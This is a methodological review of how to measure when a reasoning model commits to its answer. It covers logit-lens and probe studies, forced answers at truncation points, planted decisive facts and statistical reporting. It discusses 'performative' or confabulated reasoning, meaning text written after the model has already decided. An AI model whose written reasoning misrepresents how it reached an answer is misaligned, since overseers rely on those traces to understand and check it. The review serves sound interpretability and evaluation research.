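In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above .3 and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro.

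The lens followed the correct answer, so a trace in which the model settled on a wrong answer could never count as committed. The results therefore can't be compared directly with settling points or with the probes of Boppana and colleagues, which both follow the model's own answer.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", which they describe as text the model writes after committing to an answer. But their rule counts any mismatch in which the answer's probability changes by less than .02, including steps where the text has already stated the answer and the lens stays near zero. Such steps may be common, since about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text did. The 58.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning follows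 a decision.

They also report that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 traces. This result was almost guaranteed, because steps with a larger change in probability were not counted as confabulated. Replacing the text of these steps is a better test, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, but this may be because confabulated steps tend to come later, so those cuts kept more of the reasoning.

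Within a forward pass, the correct answer's probability was close to chance in the early layers and often rose sharply near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the last 13% of layers in 12 of 14 tests. Li and colleagues interpret this as late commitment. But the last layers also prepare the next token, so a method that reads next-token predictions may show a late rise whenever the model is about to write the answer.

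To test whether the model uses this signal, they altered the hidden state along the direction **d** that represents the answer token:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

With α = 1, this removes the answer's component. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, which reverse the component and make it larger, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The table shows how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong, with 20 questions per row:

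| Model and problems | 50% of the way through the layers | 75% | 86% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, GPQA | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |

The largest effect, 55%, is 11 questions out of 20. At high strengths the model sometimes wrote fragments of the answer token repeatedly, so some of the switches came from damage to its writing. Suppressing the answer token would also make the answer hard to write whether or not the model had decided on it. The effect peaked in late layers on ProsQA but halfway through the layers on MATH-500, so these results don't support a general rule that models commit in their last layers.

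In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, Qwen2.5-14B was looking for the minimum of an expression and wrote an inequality showing that it was at least 16. The lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. A forced answer after the inequality would probably have been 16 already. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the lens may follow the answer token rather than the solution.

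### The next word or the final answer

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, argue that probes can have the same problem. A model often names several candidate answers in its reasoning before choosing one. Just before the model writes a candidate, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it, and a probe may detect that information instead of a decision.

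Suppose the answer to a puzzle is Tomas, and the model is about to write "Mara" in order to rule her out. Han and colleagues took the hidden state at the token just before the first wrong candidate, in traces that had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would name next and a separate probe of the same kind to predict the final answer. The puzzles were synthetic, and the analysis included only traces that ended correctly:

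| Model | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) |

Chance is higher for the next candidate because it is always a wrong answer, which leaves one fewer option to guess from. For Qwen, the final answer was not reliably above chance. The next candidate was already readable at layer 20 of 32, so the pattern was not confined to the last layer.

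The probe probably scored low for the final answer because Llama had no answer yet. Llama scored at chance on these puzzles without written reasoning. The results near the end of Qwen's traces are more worrying. The probe identified the final answer with .182 accuracy 16 tokens before the conclusion first named it, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before. Two tokens after the name, accuracy had fallen to .389. Someone who saw only the .857 might conclude that the model had just decided.

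Han and colleagues checked that the probe could detect an answer by adding the correct answer's representation to Qwen's hidden states. The probe's accuracy rose to .975 when they added it at full strength, .317 at a tenth of that strength and .249 at a thirtieth. The probe could still have missed a very weak signal, or one the model represents differently.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in another setting. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with reasoning switched on, using an attention probe that read the whole trace so far. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer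 12%, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.

The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and choice of positions, and Han and colleagues don't know which difference reversed the result. An exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer, which suggests that the model alone isn't the explanation. They tried to vary model and task separately but failed because the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the synthetic puzzles. They point out that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

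They also failed to reproduce early decodability, the finding that a probe can predict the final answer near the start of a trace. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through its MMLU traces, their probe reached 29.4% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. This is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues' finding, because the probe used only the latest 64 tokens. Boppana and colleagues used a probe that covered the whole trace so far, and it averaged 64% accuracy over the same model's traces.

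Han and colleagues list further limits. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three of them related, and the main result covers only correct traces that mention a wrong candidate first. They fixed their analysis rules beforehand, but the record of those rules isn't public.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

A researcher who has both a probe's prediction and a forced answer at the same cut can compare each with the trace's final answer:

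| Probe | Forced answer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The answer is available, or both reflect a default that happens to be the final answer |
| Matches | Differs | The information is present but unused, the suffix disturbs the answer, or the probe combines clues the model has not combined |
| Differs | Matches | The model works the answer out on demand, or the probe is too weak |
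| Differs | Differs, with the same answer as the probe | The model has a temporary answer, or both reflect a candidate named nearby |

Information that is present but unused resembles what Smid and colleagues found in people. But a probe can also make an answer seem present when the model has not computed it. Suppose a model is asked which of two numbers is larger, and its hidden state contains 17 and 24 but no comparison of them. A trained probe could learn to subtract one from the other and give the right answer before the model has it.

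Boppana and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the probe was answering the questions by itself. They trained a probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But no probe can predict random labels on new questions, however much computing it does, so this control doesn't rule the possibility out. Their layer-by-layer results are more helpful. For DeepSeek-R1, the probes worked only from about layer 20 onwards. If the probe were answering the questions by itself, it should have had some success with the earlier layers too, since they also contain information about the words.

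If the model computes its answer only when asked, the answer would become readable during the elicitation suffix. To check this, the researcher can train probes on the suffix tokens as well as the trace tokens. If the probes can't read the answer at the cut but can by the third word of the suffix, the model probably worked it out after the request. This is evidence only if the probe at the cut can detect an answer when one is there, which the researcher can test by planting a signal.

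A researcher can check whether a probe has learned the wrong target by training a second probe to predict the next candidate, as Han and colleagues did. It also helps to compare the probe and the forced answer at cuts where the model has not just named an option and is not about to name one. Near a mention, the probe may pick up the coming name while the forced answer copies the previous one.

Agreement between forced answers and signals inside the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same hidden states. For example, an initial preference for option C could make both indicate C.

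Changing the hidden state and watching what follows is a more direct test. In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name changed to the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of traces, about as rarely as with no replacement. They also tried to steer the final answer itself. This failed in all 400 cases, even when the model was about to write that answer, so the method could not have detected a decision earlier in the trace.

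## Checking the measure where the decision time is known, and reporting it

When a forced answer and a probe give different decision times, a researcher usually has no third record to show which is right. But the researcher can set up cases in which nobody could decide before a certain moment, and check whether the measure ever gives an earlier time.

### A cue that comes after the signal to respond

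Terrence Stanford, Emilio Salinas and colleagues introduced such a case, the compelled-response task, in 2010. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) describes the version for monkeys. The monkey looks at a central spot, which is red or green, and two yellow dots appear to the sides. Then the spot vanishes, which is the signal to look at one of the dots immediately. The dots change color only after a gap of 50 to 250 milliseconds, one to red and the other to green. The monkey earns a reward for looking at the dot that matches the spot's color.

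The monkey has to start preparing an eye movement before it can know where to look. The time it has to use the colours is

$$\text{processing time} = \text{reaction time} - \text{gap}$$

If the eyes move 300 milliseconds after the signal and the gap was 200 milliseconds, the monkey had 100 milliseconds of processing time. The researchers call a plot of accuracy against processing time a tachometric curve.

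Accuracy must be 50% when the eyes move before the colours appear, so part of this curve is known in advance. Seideman, Stanford and Salinas (2018), in *Saccade metrics reflect decision-making dynamics during urgent choices*, collected about 37,000 trials from three monkeys. Accuracy was close to chance below 100 milliseconds of processing time, began to climb steeply at about 125 milliseconds, and passed 95% after 200 milliseconds.

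The method works only if participants don't wait for the cue. Rüter, Sprekeler and colleagues (2013), in *The Silent Period of Evidence Integration in Fast Decision Making*, checked this with three participants who responded by pressing keys. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, and reaction times rose only moderately. If the participants had waited, their accuracy would have been the same for every gap, and their reaction times would have risen by as much as the gap did.

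A change of pace shouldn't distort the curve much. *Contributions of distinct attention mechanisms to saccadic choices* explains that hurrying produces more guesses at short processing times, which lowers overall accuracy but doesn't change the curve's shape. However, Poth and Krause (2025), in *The forced-response method*, point out that urgency may make people more alert. It is an open question whether they then decide in the same way as in an unhurried task.

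Rüter and colleagues also concluded that evidence is already building up during the flat part of the curve, before accuracy rises. Their participants judged whether the lower of two short vertical lines was to the left or right of the upper one. Accuracy stayed near chance for about 250 milliseconds and then reached 75% within another 63, which suggested a very fast decision. In a further test, the first pair of lines lasted 80 milliseconds and was followed immediately by a pair with the opposite offset. If 63 milliseconds were enough to decide, the first pair should have determined the response, but the second pair dominated. The researchers acknowledge that conflicting stimuli may involve extra processes. The compelled-response task is therefore better at showing when a decision can't yet have happened than when it began.

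### Giving a model the decisive fact at a set token

For a model, the equivalent is a question that lacks a necessary fact until a chosen point in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues built questions like this to test how well models handle updates. They changed a condition in a maths problem to give it a different answer, let the model begin reasoning, and then inserted a correction that restored the original problem. Without the correction, the models almost never gave the original answer, so the correction was necessary to reach it.

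Models don't always adopt such a correction. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt, in which the model expressed doubt about the new information and continued with the old. In a timing test, this would look like a late decision. Adding a short statement in the model's own voice that the user had supplied the update solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions.

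*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses a stricter control with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. At a set step, the researchers write one of three messages into a reserved space. The message supports the correct answer, supports a particular wrong answer, or reports that the evidence is missing. The three runs are identical up to that step.

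The same design would work with an ordinary reasoning trace. The question could be what Mia pays for some notebooks at £7 each plus £4 for delivery, with the number of notebooks left out. The trace first sets out the method, and then a sentence at token 600 gives the number as 23, which makes the answer £165. In other copies that sentence gives a different number, and in one it leaves the number unknown. All the copies share their first 600 tokens, so a greedy forced answer at an earlier cut is the same in all of them. With ten different numbers, a lucky guess can match the final answer in only one copy.

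The position of the fact should vary too, for instance by placing it at token 200, 600 or 1,000. If it were always at token 600, a faulty measure that put every decision at token 620 would pass the check.

The fact must also be one that the model can't work out for itself. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead added a wrong concluding sentence to the end of each trace and measured which action the model then preferred. They had decided beforehand that the model should follow this planted conclusion at least 90% of the time. It did so in 10.3% of cases with one way of reading its choice and 50.0% with the other, because it worked out its own answer again from the policy in the prompt. They declared the experiment void and drew no conclusion from it.

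### Evidence that arrives one item at a time

A researcher can also supply evidence gradually. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis, with 256 test cases per field. Before seeing any evidence, one model gave the true outcome an average probability of .729 in one field, and all 16 pieces raised this by only .050. A confidence threshold of .70 would often have placed the model's decision before it saw the first piece. The researchers therefore also measured how far the evidence moved each model from its own starting point.

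In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) traced how models weigh evidence that arrives in sequence. They gave each model one letter per conversation turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The basic condition had 40 letters, split 22 to 18. Six other conditions changed the length to 20 or 60 letters, changed the lead to 2, 6 or 8 letters, or mixed in other letters as distractors. They tested seven models on 200 sequences per condition.

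The researchers filled in the response "WAIT" after every letter except the last. Each model then answered from the same conversation twice, once directly and once after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. To find out which letters had influenced the answer, the researchers fitted

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

where *x*ₜᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which target appeared at position *i* of sequence *t*, and 0 for a distractor. *T* is the number of letters, *y*ₜ is how strongly the model favoured one target at the end, *b* is a constant preference for one of them, and εₜ is the remaining error. The weight *w*ᵢ shows how much a letter at position *i* counted. A model that counts properly gives every position the same weight.

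Direct answers were about as accurate as uninformed guesses, and on average less accurate in all but the two conditions with the largest proportional leads. They depended far too much on the last few letters. With reasoning, the models did better, and the letters had nearly equal weight in their answers. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model usually went through the letters again and wrote down its counts. The amount of reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the result was.

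Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning builds a count the model did not already have. They did not test whether the model's activations held a running count, and they chose the detailed examples for illustration. The models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token.

The evidence was complete at the last letter, but the model could not use it in a direct answer, which makes the timing hard to check. A measure that put the decision 500 tokens later could be correct, because the model might have needed those tokens to count. The decisive fact should therefore be one the model can use at once. To check that it can, the researcher can put the number of notebooks in the question and see whether the model answers correctly without reasoning.

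In a second experiment, models played ten 20-letter games in a row without reasoning and were told after each one whether they were right. Their answers got worse over the ten games while their confidence rose, so a confidence threshold would have registered decisions more readily in the later games. Xue and colleagues also marked where each example trace first named its eventual answer, but they did not treat this as the time of the decision.

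### Simulated traces with a known step

A researcher can use simulated traces to test the analysis separately from the model. For example, they could generate 2,000 lists of answers that switch to the final answer at token 1,150 and then match it 98% of the time at each later cut. The analysis should recover token 1,150 as precisely as the spacing of the cuts allows.

This simulation would show that stray answers after the switch can make the settling point too late, and that this happens more often with more cuts. With six cuts after the switch, 11% of the lists contain a stray answer among them. With 30 cuts, 45% do. The researcher can use the simulation to choose a smoothing rule before looking at real data. The simulated traces should also include lucky defaults and gradual rises, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

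### What counts as a pass

First, the measure must not place any decision before the decisive fact. If it makes no such error on 200 separate questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Second, the delay between the fact and the measured decision must be small and stable. With cuts every 20 tokens after the fact, a researcher might require a median delay of at most 40 tokens, and medians that differ by no more than 20 tokens across positions and suffixes.

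Plotting the measured time against the token where the fact appears makes errors easy to see. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar plot of commitment time against the point where the answer became readable in the text. On the diagonal of such a plot, the two times are equal. In a test with a known fact, the points should form a line just above the diagonal and parallel to it. Other patterns suggest particular faults:

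| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Some decisions come before the fact | Lucky defaults, or a clue to the answer in the prompt |
| The delay is long everywhere | The model doubts the fact or needs several steps to use it |
| The delay depends on the suffix | The request affects the answer |
| The measured time is the same wherever the fact appears | The measure responds to the length of the text, not its content |

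A measure that passes this test can identify when a model reaches an answer that depends on one fact. Most real problems take several steps, so a harder test would use worked solutions in which every step is necessary. Garcia stopped models after each step of their own solutions and found that fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step. A measure that placed many decisions that early would be suspect.

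Passing this check also doesn't show that the measure detects commitment. If a later sentence corrects the number of notebooks to 31, the answer should change to £221, much as the second pair of lines overrode the first. Fresh continuations are still needed to find out whether the model would change its answer without a correction.

### A study with 48,000 forced answers

Suppose a researcher has a measure that passes and wants to know when a model settles on its answers to 200 questions. The model writes 10 traces per question. The researcher cuts each one at 12 lags (0, 100, 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,200, 1,600, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens) and uses two suffixes at each cut:

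$$200 \times 10 \times 12 \times 2 = 48{,}000$$

This is the maximum, because when a trace ends early, its final answer is reused at the later lags. If the traces average 4,000 tokens and the forced answers average 16, the whole study takes about 8.8 million tokens.

The 48,000 answers are not independent. At zero tokens, the model has only the question and the suffix, so the 10 copies for each question are identical, and the 4,000 greedy answers at that lag contain at most 400 separate observations. At later lags, an easy question tends to produce right answers in all its traces, and neighbouring cuts share most of their text.

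*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a formula from survey research for this problem:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers per question, which is 240 in this study, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Dividing 48,000 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. For an overall accuracy of 60%, the results would be:

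| Correlation | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48,000 | ±0.4 points |
| .1 | 1,928 | ±2.2 points |
| .3 | 660 | ±3.7 points |
| .5 | 398 | ±4.8 points |
| 1 | 200 | ±6.8 points |

The formula assumes that all pairs of answers to a question are equally correlated, so it is only a planning aid. It also applies to an overall average, whereas an estimate of the change between two lags can be more precise because each question is compared with itself.

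Adding questions usually helps more than adding traces per question. Each trace has one settling point, and if settling points from the same question have a correlation of .5, the 2,000 traces are equivalent to about 364 independent ones. Doubling the number of traces per question raises this only to 381. Using 400 questions with five traces each keeps the same total but raises the equivalent number to 667. Ten traces per question make sense mainly if the researcher also wants to know how much the timing varies between attempts.

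### Resampling whole questions

To calculate an interval, the researcher draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and includes all 240 answers to a question each time it is drawn. The researcher then recalculates the result from this set, and repeats both steps, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two conditions that use the same questions, the researcher should use the same selection for both in each draw.

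*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers in this way. Xue and colleagues did much the same with whole conversations, because the ten games in a conversation influence one another. If several questions are versions of one template, as the notebook problems are, the researcher should resample whole templates.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a formula that also accounts for related questions. But such formulas can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations for *Position* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every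 sample size. Two hundred questions are probably enough for the main result here, but a subgroup of 20 would need more care.

Resampling can't correct for widely spaced cuts. Suppose most traces are still unsettled at token 2,000 but have settled by the next cut, at token 3,000. The recorded median is then 3,000. If nearly every resample gives the same median, the interval will run from 3,000 to 3,000, although the true median could be almost anywhere between 2,000 and 3,000. The researcher should report that range as well as the interval.

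Making an extra cut halfway between two cuts that gave different answers, then repeating this in the half that contains the change, narrows a 1,000-token range to about 31 tokens in five rounds. Shifting the cuts by a random amount in each trace also helps, because the rounding errors then don't all fall in the same place.

### What to report

The report should state exactly how it defines a decision. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct forced answer, whereas *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* requires every later answer to be correct too. Suppose a ten-step trace gives the correct answer at step 2, wrong answers at steps 3 to 5, and the correct answer from step 6 onwards. By the formula in *Drop the Act*, 89% of the reasoning comes after the decision under the first definition and 44% under the second.

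The definition should also state which answers count as the same. Lorup, for instance, treats two answers as the same if both are correct or both are wrong in the same way.

Excluding every trace with an invalid answer can remove a large share of the data. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) excluded 1,163 traces from one model because they gave an invalid answer at some cut, and it warns that the results for that model describe only the remaining traces. If 3% of forced answers are invalid, independently of one another, this rule removes 31% of traces with 12 cuts and one suffix, and 52% with two suffixes.

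For the study planned here, the report should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Definition | The rule for a decision, any smoothing or threshold, and which answers count as equal |
| Exclusions | How many questions, traces and forced answers dropped out, and why |
| Suffixes | The exact wording, with separate results for each |
| Token caps | The limits for traces and forced answers, and how many reached them |
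| Traces that never settle | How many matched the final answer only at the very end, and how many hit the limit first |
| Intervals | What the researcher resampled, and the spacing of cuts around the main result |
| Analyses fixed beforehand | The main comparison, the exclusion rules and the standard for a pass |

Mo and colleagues set a good example by stating their caps, which were 16,000 tokens per trace on two sets of problems and 32,000 on the hardest.

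Fixing the analysis beforehand matters because a researcher can choose between many definitions, smoothing rules and subgroups. Among 20 comparisons with no real effect, an average of one will pass a 5% test by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a workable procedure. After finding a pattern in 31 combinations of model and test, the researchers fixed their analysis script and six criteria before looking at four new combinations. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the script so that any later change could be detected, and promised to report all six outcomes.

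### Signs that a published figure is unsafe

A reader should be cautious when a paper on decision timing has any of these features:

- The sample size is the number of forced answers, and the intervals ignore which question each answer came from.
- The paper doesn't state the spacing of the cuts, or reports a difference in timing that is smaller than the spacing.
- The result covers only correct traces, or only questions on which reasoning helped, but the conclusion is about reasoning in general.
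- The decision is the first correct answer, with no check on whether that answer lasted.
- A confidence threshold is the only evidence of commitment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the chance of a later switch was still 8.9% when confidence was above .9.
- There is only one suffix, or no cut at zero tokens.
- Many traces hit the token limit, and the analysis treats their last forced answer as final.
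- The paper claims that two conditions have the same timing because it found no significant difference, although the interval is wide enough to include a large one.
- The method has never recovered a decision time that the researchers knew in advance.
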